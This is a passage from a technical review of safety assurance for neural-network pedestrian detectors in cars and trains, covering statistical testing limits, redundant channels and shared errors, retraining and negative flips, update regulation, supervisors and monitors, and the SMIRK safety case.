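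The 6,019 frames from nuScenes came from only 150 continuous recordings, and the 3,769 from KITTI came from only 45. Frames from one recording share the same road, weather and vehicles. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as a sample, 168 of their 240 tests were conclusive, but only 5 were when they counted each recording as one sample. Counted that way, neither dataset was large enough to confirm even the 1% limit.

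Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions of inputs be identical, not just similar. In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode. Years of records may not include that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail each time, even though the old and new inputs differ in only that respect.

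Patel and Jung found that test results did not always carry over from clear weather to rain. They chose one threshold in clear weather to limit wrong detections to 10%. The average share of wrong detections was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections was slightly better in rain, so it did not reveal the increase. The comparison treats frames as independent, and the rainy recordings came from different places, so rain may not be the only cause.

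A team can reduce this problem by testing each condition separately. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. If the network meets the limit in clear weather and in rain, it meets it for any mixture of the two. But every condition needs its own 3/p samples. According to Patel and Jung, *CUBICS* (2026) combines estimates for individual situations by weighting each by its expected frequency.

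Weighting is essential if the tests concentrate on difficult cases, as in the test set with extra wheelchair users. Such tests may find more faults, but Zhao and colleagues point out that fixing them does not necessarily make a system much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years.

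The testers must also notice every failure. If the system misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, the failure may go unrecorded. When the system brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts have to reconstruct this from recorded data, and the result depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved.

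Finally, the system must not change during the test. If developers retrain the network after 20 million hours, the results from those hours apply to a network that is no longer in use. Some engineers have tried to avoid restarting the test by extrapolating from the improvement after each repair. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach their aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. The method has even less basis for a network, because retraining does not repair one fault at a time.

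### Dividing the task among redundant channels

The usual way to reduce testing is to build a system from several detectors and test each one to a more modest standard. The German project HiDyVe studied this approach for freight trains that run without staff on board. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) begin with the network that detects obstacles on the track. They analyse its layers mathematically to divide all possible images into classes, then use these classes in a statistical test to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. Because the classes come from the network's own calculations, they avoid the problem of images that look alike to a person but not to the network.

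The complete detector has three subsystems, each with two channels. If the three subsystems disagree, the system falls back to its safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, low enough for SIL 3, even with cameras as the only sensors. They restrict this result to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detectors on faster trains.

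The 10⁻⁷ figure comes from a model of the system, not from 30 million hours of operation, and the model requires the subsystems to fail independently. If three subsystems each missed one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a billion. If just 1% of one subsystem's misses also affected the other two, all three would miss about one obstacle in 100,000. Butler and Finelli had already objected that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. A freight train can also stop safely when its detectors disagree, but a car that brakes at every disagreement creates a new hazard.

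BMW's framework deals with this second problem by having three channels vote, so that the car brakes if any two detect an obstacle. A single faulty channel therefore cannot cause ghost braking or prevent necessary braking. Werling and colleagues also settle the classification dispute in a practical way, by leaving programming bugs to the methods of ISO 26262 and treating the limitations of perception statistically.

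Their introductory example has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, which miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. For each sensor with *k* misses in *n* encounters, they estimate the failure probability as

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Adding one miss and two encounters prevents a sensor with no recorded misses from appearing perfect. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

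p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data as the design needs. For the partly blocked lane, with its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, testing the whole system would take two million successful trials. By the same formulas, about 2,450 encounters would be enough if none of the three sensors failed in any of them.

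These estimates are averages over the possible failure probabilities, and they are less cautious than 95% upper limits. Those limits are about 0.0030, 0.0047 and 0.0063 for the three sensors, and combining them gives a failure probability nearly six times as high. Dependence between the sensors could matter more. If one encounter in 10,000 involved an object that two sensors always miss, that alone would make the combined failure probability about ten times as high. There is a 90% chance that no such object would appear in 1,000 encounters.

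Werling and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing stationary objects, which both radar and laser scanners can mistake for background. They train the channels on separate data, run experiments to find conditions that affect several sensors, and include those conditions in a simulation of the whole system. In their worked example, the first simulation gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour for the partly blocked lane alone, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for human drivers in all situations, so they limited how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane. They chose their numbers for clarity, not realism, so the example illustrates the method and can't be used to judge the BMW system's safety.

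### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/p rule does not account for anything the testers knew beforehand. Bayesian methods include such knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the test results, but an assessor may choose a convenient prior. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits that statement.

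In a simple version, the assessor has prior confidence *a* that the failure rate is no higher than a strict target λ₀, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit *b*. The least favourable prior places all the probability *a* exactly at λ₀ and the rest just above *b*. After *t* hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below *b* is at least

a·e^(−λ₀t) / ( a·e^(−λ₀t) + (1 − a)·e^(−bt) )

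For a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and a limit of 10⁻⁷, this gives the following results.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 75% | 21 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the assessor needs slightly more testing than under the 3/p rule. With 90%, the required testing falls by almost three quarters to 8.3 million hours, which is still about 950 years for one car. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, so the assessor must be able to defend it. A careful development process or experience with similar systems might justify a high prior for ordinary software, but a high prior is harder to justify for a network because many of the usual methods do not apply to its weights.

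Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release vehicles in stages. A small fleet drives first, and each period without failures justifies a larger fleet. Evidence accumulates slowly without a strong prior. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, *T* hours without a failure give a probability of T/(T + h) that the next *h* hours will also be free of failures. A thousand cars that together drive 300,000 hours in a year without a failure would therefore give 95% confidence of no failures for only about the next 16,000 hours, or 19 days of driving at the same rate.

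Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use incomplete failure records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total of four failures, the assessor does not know how many were of each kind.

Other researchers have extended the Bayesian approach to systems that change, so that hours driven before an update can count as evidence about the updated system. Some of these calculations assume that the update improved the system, so developers would have to show that retraining improved a network before using them.

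## What happens to the safety evidence when a network is retrained?

Retraining gives a network new weights, so test results, failure rates and proofs for the old weights no longer apply. The hazard analysis, the requirements, the test images and most of the evidence for the surrounding code remain useful. But the team has to test the whole network again, even if the goal was only to correct one kind of mistake.

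### Impact analysis

Functional safety standards require a controlled process for changing software. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, the team analyses and evaluates each change request, implements the change and documents the result. The analysis is meant to keep the work in proportion to the change. Part 7 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) describes an impact analysis, in which engineers work out which other parts of the software a modification will affect before they make it. They then re-verify the changed module, all the affected modules or the complete system, depending on how many modules are affected, how critical they are and what kind of change it is. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

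This saves a lot of effort with modular code. Suppose a programmer corrects the time-to-collision program so that it no longer divides by zero when the closing speed is zero. Only the pedestrian check uses the program's result, so the team re-verifies those two modules but not the radar software.

To find the affected parts, engineers follow the links between requirements, code, tests and earlier safety analyses. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues say that these links and the accompanying documents are the most important thing to have in place, because the analysis is extremely difficult and costly without them. They also report that poor impact analyses have delayed products by months or even years.

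For a pedestrian detector, the links lead only to the network as a whole. If the team adds images of wheelchair users and retrains, nearly every weight may change, and every output depends on those weights. Retraining only the last layer would leave most weights unchanged, but every output still depends on that layer. An impact analysis can therefore rule out effects on the radar software, but not on the detection of any particular group of pedestrians.

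Hours driven with the old weights also no longer count as evidence, because IEC 61508-7 allows developers to use operating experience only from an identical version of the software.

### Newly wrong answers

A negative flip is an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in a test set of *N* images:

NFR = (1/N) · (number of images with ŷ_old = y and ŷ_new ≠ y)

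Suppose retraining reduces a detector's error rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. In a million frames, the results might be:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 975,000 | 5,000 |
| Old network wrong | 7,000 | 13,000 |

The new network makes 2,000 fewer mistakes than the old one. It corrects the old network's mistakes on 7,000 frames (0.7%), but it gets 5,000 frames (0.5%) wrong that the old network got right, and these make up 28% of its mistakes. The update is probably an improvement if those 5,000 frames are spread over many situations. But if they include most of the frames that show people lying on the road, the update has created a hazard that the old safety case had ruled out.

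A small test set may not be enough to confirm the improvement. With 10,000 independent images, the team would expect about 50 newly wrong answers and 70 newly right ones. The difference of 20 has a standard deviation of about √(50 + 70), or 11, so chance alone could plausibly produce it.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips for several kinds of update on ImageNet:

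| Update | Old error | New error | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run, nothing else changed | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 50 layers instead of 18 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500, tested on the original 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

These error rates are far higher than a pedestrian detector's would be, so the flip rates do not apply directly to such a detector. The last row matters for road use because developers may need to add a class, such as electric scooter riders. Adding one could make the detector worse at recognising its existing classes.

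Testers would save work if they could predict which answers will flip. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to occur on images that networks are uncertain about, but uncertainty did not clearly separate the flips from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals in language models, such as a model's confidence and how far its output moved between versions, and found none that worked universally. A team therefore can't limit its regression tests to the images that seem most at risk.

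Repeating the old tests can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old network classified both an image and a slightly altered version correctly, but the new network classifies only the original correctly. The team has to repeat its robustness tests as well.

### New data or chance?

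The first row of Yan and colleagues' table shows that retraining can cause many negative flips even without new data. Before attributing a mistake or an improvement to new images, a team needs to know how much would have changed without them. It can estimate this by retraining on the old data with different seeds.

Suppose the SMIRK team adds images of wheelchair users. It trains five networks on the old images and five on the old and new images together, then tests all ten on 1,000 images of wheelchair users and 1,000 of empty shopping trolleys. The results might be:

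| Mistakes per 1,000 images | Five networks, old data | Five networks, old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users missed | 91 to 112, average 102 | 55 to 70, average 63 |
| Trolleys mistaken for people | 18 to 31, average 24 | 21 to 35, average 28 |

The two ranges for wheelchair users are far apart, so the new images clearly help the network find them. The ranges for trolleys overlap, so the small increase could be due to chance. If the team had trained only one network of each kind, it might have compared 18 false alarms with 35 and concluded that the new images had nearly doubled the number.

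Using the same seed for both groups would not remove the need for several runs, because additional images change the mini-batches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that churn on CIFAR-10 fell only from 8.0% to 5.7% when runs shared just their starting weights.

The control explains what the data did, but the team still has to test the particular network it intends to release.

### Training the new network to keep the old answers

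Starting from the old weights, known as a warm start, does not guarantee that a retrained network keeps its old behaviour. Yan and colleagues tried it with additional data and still found negative flips, which are inputs that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Even when they started two networks from the same pretrained weights and trained both on the same collection of plant and animal images, the second network had negative flips on 7.77% of the images.

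A more effective method is distillation, which penalises the new network during training if its outputs differ from those of the old one. Ordinary distillation also teaches the new network to copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, gives more weight to images that the old network got right. It adds the following to the usual loss:

Σ (α + β · rᵢ) · ½ ‖s_new(xᵢ) − s_old(xᵢ)‖²

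Here *s* is a network's raw scores for each class, before it converts them into confidences, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the old network was right about image *i* and 0 otherwise. The best result came with α = 1 and β = 5. With β = 20, the error rate rose to 33.55% and the benefit disappeared.

Another method uses an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores the software averages. The averaging cancels some of the random differences between training runs. In this comparison, the researchers retrained 18-layer networks on unchanged data:

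| Method | New error | Newly wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | None |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | Higher error |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | Slightly higher error |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% | 16 times the computation in use |

An ensemble is accurate and stable, but a car's computer would have to run 16 networks on every frame. Focal distillation adds no computation in the car, but it can limit how much retraining improves accuracy. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training images, focal distillation reduced newly wrong answers from 3.98% to 2.85%, but the new network's error rate was 24.77%, compared with 23.65% without distillation. Newly right answers must therefore have fallen from about 8.9% to 6.5%, so the method lost about two corrections for every new mistake it prevented.

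That is a questionable exchange for a safety function. A missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not the old network would have detected them, so if all mistakes are equally harmful, the network that makes fewer is safer. There are still good reasons to limit negative flips, since drivers may rely on behaviour they have seen before and engineers may have tuned other software to the old network's outputs. A team could also give the most weight to images of hazards that the old network handled well, instead of protecting all its answers equally.

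Researchers have proposed several alternatives. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) mixes the weights of the old and new networks, which moves the result back towards the old behaviour. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions a method by Xie and colleagues that starts from a strict limit on the flip rate, possibly zero, but relaxes it into a training penalty, so it does not guarantee zero flips on the road. The same paper mentions systems that keep the old network running and choose between the old and new answers for each input. The car must then run both networks and have a reliable way to choose between their answers.

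### A passenger counter that has to pass every time

*Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (Jahn and Siebert, 2022) shows how a company can handle repeated retraining when every version has to pass a formal test. The network uses depth-camera recordings of bus and train doors to count people getting on and off. Transport companies use the counts to divide ticket revenue, so a mistake costs money but doesn't injure anyone.

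German transport associations generally validate counters under the VDV 457 recommendation. In 2018, according to *Introducing the Partitioned Equivalence Test* (2021), an equivalence test replaced the older statistical test, which a counter could pass if there was no evidence that it was biased. The new test limits the user's risk of accepting an inadequate counter to 5%. To pass at the 99% level, the supplier must show that the counter's systematic error, including statistical uncertainty, is below 1%.

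Jahn and Siebert trained networks for all 320 combinations of four data groups, two training-set sizes, ten seeds for the starting weights and four seeds for the rest of training. To estimate each network's chance of passing, they repeatedly drew samples, for example of 3,600 videos, from its measured errors and counted how often a sample met the criterion. More training data helped most. Networks trained with one pair of seeds were almost certain to fail with the smaller training sets, whichever group of videos they used. A company that fixed its seeds for repeatability could have picked that pair.

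They also had to correct a fault that ordinary videos rarely revealed. The original network could not count beyond about 100 passengers. When they repeated a one-person boarding video 200 times, the highest count was 91. A new final layer that adds up the counts from successive frames raised the average count to 197. However, the redesigned networks performed worse on average in scenes without large crowds, which a test of large crowds alone would have missed.

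Jahn and Siebert converted a network to integers for older onboard computers, then fully validated the result as if it were an unrelated network. This was sensible because conversion lowered the average quality but turned some mediocre networks into very good ones.

They can use this approach because a validation takes about 3,600 videos. For a braking function at the SIL 3 limit, the same rule would require 30 million failure-free hours for every version.

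### Keeping track of versions

After an update, investigators need to know which network was in a particular car and how the developers made it. Configuration management records every version of the software and controls changes to it. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists what developers must keep under configuration management, including requirements, source code, test plans and results, and all the tools used to create or test the software.

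For a network, the equivalent records also need to cover the images, labels, training settings, seeds, weights and converted file. Version numbers may not identify the software precisely enough. Jahn and Siebert found that the same version of a training program gave different results depending on where they got it. They solved this by storing the complete software environment and identifying it by a hash, a short code calculated from the stored files, which changes if any of them changes.

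### Approval of updates

The simplest approach for a regulator is to approve one frozen network and require a new assessment for any other. This keeps the evidence tied to the weights in use, but it can delay improvements. Myklebust and colleagues point out that an impact analysis should also consider the risk of leaving the network unchanged. For example, if the detector doesn't reliably recognize a new type of scooter, the scooter's riders remain at risk until the network is updated.

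UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries, requires car manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates, including those sent over the air. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects an approved function and, if so, whether the approval needs an extension. The manufacturer must also record the software versions and confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. If installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules make updates traceable and safe to install, but they do not specify how many cases a retrained detector may get wrong that the previous version got right.

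The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for medical devices by allowing manufacturers to obtain approval for certain future changes in advance. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria
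- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they affect one another

For example, a manufacturer of software that detects eye disease could plan to retrain it for a new type of camera. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the new network without another marketing submission, but only if the network meets the agreed criteria.

This shifts part of the approval from a particular network to the procedure for producing and testing its successors. That suits retraining, because nobody can inspect the future weights, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the acceptance criteria. A protocol that checked only average accuracy would accept the update from 2.0% to 1.8% error regardless of which patients the new network got wrong and the old one got right. A stronger protocol would limit the error rate for each important group and the number of negative flips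 in the most dangerous cases.

For functional safety, the annex on IEC 61508-3 in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) suggests a similar "model change protocol". Developers would write it during safety planning to define what triggers a change, such as a detected anomaly, and what the team must then do. But the annex does not cover networks like the pedestrian detector, so it does not specify what their protocols should contain.

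### Learning during operation

A network that learns while in use changes without going through any of these steps. The technical report's example classification therefore allows AI that is part of a safety function, or can affect one indirectly, to learn only offline, during development. It allows learning in operation only for AI that the design keeps separate enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. This would allow a car's music recommendation system to keep learning in use but not its pedestrian detector.

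The main concern is that the network gradually drifts away from its tested behaviour. According to the report, repeated observations can also make the network better at common cases at the expense of rare but real ones. A car that drives mostly on motorways might adapt to traffic there and get worse at detecting children near a school.

Learning on the road also lacks reliable labels. If a car passes a dark shape without braking and nothing happens, that outcome does not establish whether the shape was a shadow or a person who stepped back. If every car learned separately, a million cars could soon have a million different networks, so tests of one would no longer cover the others.

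Manufacturers can still learn from operation without letting the cars retrain themselves. The cars can send unusual recordings to the developers, who label them, retrain the network offline, test it and distribute a new frozen version. Every car then gets the same tested weights, but the improvement arrives later than if each car adapted immediately.

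## Can safeguards around the network, or formal proof, make up for its unpredictability?

Safeguards around a network can block many of its false alarms. They are much less effective against missed pedestrians, because noticing a miss requires some other way of recognising people. Formal proof can show that the network's output for a particular image will not change when the pixels change slightly, but it cannot show that a detector finds pedestrians, because nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms a proof could use.

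ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, favours a robust architecture over improving the AI alone. It describes a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that limits the network's commands, and redundant networks that vote. Engineers can use these separately or together.

### A back-up that takes over

A back-up architecture adds a monitor, a switch and a conventional program to the network. For the pedestrian detector it could work like this:

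1. The network analyses the camera image while the monitor looks for signs of trouble in the image, the answer or both.
2. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the switch passes the network's answer to the brakes.
3. If it finds a problem, the switch hands control to the back-up, which might brake for any large object on the radar.

The monitor has to be quick. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres per hour takes about 24 metres. If the monitor needs one second to detect a problem, the car travels another 19 metres before it starts braking.

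The back-up can also be a "null action", such as switching the function off. This prevents ghost braking, but if someone is on the road, only the driver can then avoid hitting them. Braking instead would help protect that person but could cause ghost braking, so the pedestrian detector has no single safe state to switch to.

### A supervisor that limits commands

A supervisor leaves the network in control but restricts its commands to a safe range. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage, and the 2018 review by Borg and colleagues recommended it for cars. For instance, a conventional program could permit emergency braking only when radar confirms an object less than four seconds away. If the network then mistook a shadow on an empty road for a person, the car would not brake suddenly.

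The supervisor could also limit how long the car brakes. Braking for half a second at 8 metres per second squared reduces the speed by 14 kilometres per hour, so a false alarm would be much less dangerous. But if the pedestrian is real, a car travelling at 70 kilometres per hour would still be moving at about 56. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the system behaves like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of having a network.

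A moving car doesn't respond instantly, so the supervisor must also act before it is too late. Control engineers handle this with barrier functions. For a stationary object at distance *d*, a car with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* can use

B = d − v²/(2a)

As long as B is at least zero, full braking will stop the car in time. During full braking, both terms of B shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A supervisor that brakes fully when B reaches zero therefore provably prevents the collision, if the measurements and the assumed deceleration are right. But neither the proof nor the supervisor distinguishes between kinds of object, so the car would also brake fully for a plastic bag.

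### Which part carries the safety level?

A monitor can easily catch an excessive braking command by checking it against the radar's distance and speed. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because the network's output is "no pedestrian", which is correct for most frames. The monitor would have to recognise people itself, which conventional programs do badly.

The architecture clause of ISO/IEC TR 5469 doesn't set safety levels for the parts of a system, but ISO 26262 has rules for dividing a requirement between two independent parts that could each meet it alone. An ASIL D requirement can be split into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Anything the two parts share, such as a voter, stays at D.

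| Architecture, for an ASIL D requirement | Network | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional back-up | QM | Monitor, switch and back-up at D |
| Supervisor | QM | Supervisor at D |
| Two redundant networks | B each | Voter at D |

IEC 61508 has a similar rule. Two independent parts suitable for SIL 2 can together support a SIL 3 function, but adding more of them does not raise the level further.

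For ghost braking, the arrangement in the supervisor row is realistic. The supervisor alone prevents the hazard, so the network can have the lowest level. For missed pedestrians, no conventional part can meet the requirement alone, so the network keeps the full level. Two networks at ASIL B would be easier to justify than one at ASIL D, but many of the methods required at B still don't work on a network's weights.

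This is less serious for a driver-assistance system such as SMIRK than for a driverless car, because a driver can usually brake after a miss. SMIRK's supervisor protects against ghost braking, the hazard that the driver cannot control.

### Two networks and their shared errors

Suppose two networks each err once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both err in the same case once in a million. If they share a tenth of their errors, both err about once in 10,000 cases. With *p* for the error rate of each network and β for the share of errors in common, the probability is approximately

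P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of errors in common | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Shared errors soon account for most of the cases where both networks fail, even if each network is made more accurate. If each network erred once in 100,000 cases and they shared a tenth of their errors, both would be wrong on the same case once in a million. If their errors were independent, this would happen once in ten billion cases.

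The voting rule also affects which errors become rarer. If the car brakes when either network detects a person, misses become rarer but false alarms nearly double. If it brakes only when both detect a person, false alarms become rarer but misses nearly double. A majority vote of three independent networks would reduce both kinds of error to about three in a million. But if one error in ten affected all three, the rate would again be about one in 10,000.

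ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a method in which developers train several networks independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes different architectures, training data or starting weights, but it assumes the benefit and does not measure it. Yan and colleagues' measurements of retrained networks on ImageNet allow a check, because the errors that are not "newly wrong" are errors that both networks make:

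| Difference between the two networks | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, measured | Share of the more accurate network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 9.2% | 23.9% | 79% |
| 18 or 50 layers | 7.8% | 21.0% | 81% |
| Twice as many images per class | 6.8% | 19.7% | 83% |

None of these changes made the networks fail independently. The researchers were trying to improve the networks, so a deliberate effort to make them fail differently might do more. ImageNet is also a hard test with 1,000 classes, so two networks can be wrong about an image in different ways, which a comparison would reveal. A pedestrian detector has only two answers, so two detectors that are both wrong will agree. For two-class networks that are calibrated as a group, Jordan's result implies that two training runs share about half their errors. Adding a second network trained from a different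 seed would then only halve the miss rate, even with the voting rule that best prevents misses.

Independently written versions of ordinary software can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote the same program. Twenty-four of the versions had faults, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced some common faults to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. A shared labelling rule could have a similar effect on neural networks. If two teams both excluded wheelchair users from their labels, their detectors would have the same blind spot.

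Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment on AI-written programs in which a majority vote of three cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, programs from different AI models failed together less often, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls the fraction of the ideal gain that is achieved "redundancy effectiveness". The same calculation for the first row of the ImageNet table gives about 30%.

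Giving redundant networks different sensors is more promising than training them from different random seeds, because a radar reading does not depend on the colour of someone's coat. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists diverse sensors among its measures, along with separate teams, labelling rules, training data and hardware. It also calls for evidence, including simulation, that redundant networks have no failures in common, but a simulation can provide that evidence only for the situations it includes.

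### SMIRK's open safety case

SMIRK combines a network with a supervisor. Borg and colleagues published its code, its safety case and 185 gigabytes of labelled data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence, from safety requirements to integration test results. The result is a large set of documents, even for one simulated country road.

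The detector has about 7.5 million weights. Its developers trained it on three simulated adults, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and kept other figures for testing. Engineers who had not helped develop it did the final verification with a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, and in one the car had barely slowed when it hit the person. SMIRK never braked in another 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and similar shapes, or in 13 repeats with slightly different speeds and positions. These 26 tests are good evidence that the parts work together, but by the 3/p rule they show only that the probability of ghost braking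 is below about 11% per encounter.

The safety case's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so they exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road. The detector found only 84% of people who were partly visible at the edge of the image.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

SMIRK's supervisor includes an autoencoder, a second network that checks whether an image resembles the training data. One half of it compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, and the other half tries to rebuild the image from them. Because the autoencoder practised only on training images, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an image *x* if the average squared difference from the rebuilt image *x′* is too large:

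(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

where *n* is the number of values in the image.

The final verification shows the benefit and the cost for objects within 80 metres:

| | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a person, and SMIRK could not have met its limit on false positives without it. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false positive it removed. All of these correct detections were within 50 metres of the car, where braking is most urgent.

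The construction worker appeared in 2,546 (92%) of the rejected detections. The detector had detected him in nearly every image, although he was not in its training data. The autoencoder probably rejected these detections because he looked unlike the people in the training data, a difference it is designed to flag. In an earlier test with a man and a woman dressed more like those people, it had added only 20 misses. An unfamiliar image may therefore show either an object that the car should ignore or a person who was not in the training data, and the autoencoder cannot distinguish between the two.

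Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for one of them. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit.

SMIRK runs the autoencoder only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so the autoencoder can cancel braking but never start it. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object, whatever later images show. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.

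### Watching the detector's answers

A monitor can sometimes catch a missed detection by comparing a network's successive outputs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator that requires its confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames once it has classified something within 30 metres as a pedestrian. When glare hid a person for 12 frames, the monitor raised an alarm because the detector had suddenly lost a pedestrian it had been following.

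In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6% per scenario. A rate just below that limit could still be far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. The researchers counted failures with the same rule that the monitor enforces, which makes a high detection rate more likely.

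In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it contains the true identity of every object, but a car on the road has no such information. The existing rule also cannot help a person whom the detector never recognises.

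SAFEXPLAIN, the European project on this conflict, works with similar checks. According to CORDIS, by March 2024 its partners had methods to ask three questions about each prediction:

- Does the input differ from the training data, like a dog in front of a system trained only on people?
- Is the network trustworthy for this input, even if the input looks familiar?
- Does the image contain enough information, or do objects overlap too much?

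The project also designed architectures for three roles: AI that only supplies additional safety information, AI that intervenes in managing safety, and AI that performs the safety function itself. The pedestrian detector belongs in the last group. By then the partners had moved the car, rail and space case studies to the project's NVIDIA computer, and HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) announced a demonstration with a "toy example" from each field. Neither source gives miss or false-alarm rates like SMIRK's, so these design and integration results do not show how much safer the architectures make a system.

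### What a robustness certificate proves

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a set, whereas testing covers only selected inputs. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. A certificate for an image *x* and a limit ε, as Le and Cao define it, proves that

‖x₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x), for every x₀

The left side means that no pixel value in *x₀* differs from the corresponding value in *x* by more than ε. The right side means that the network gives both images the same class.

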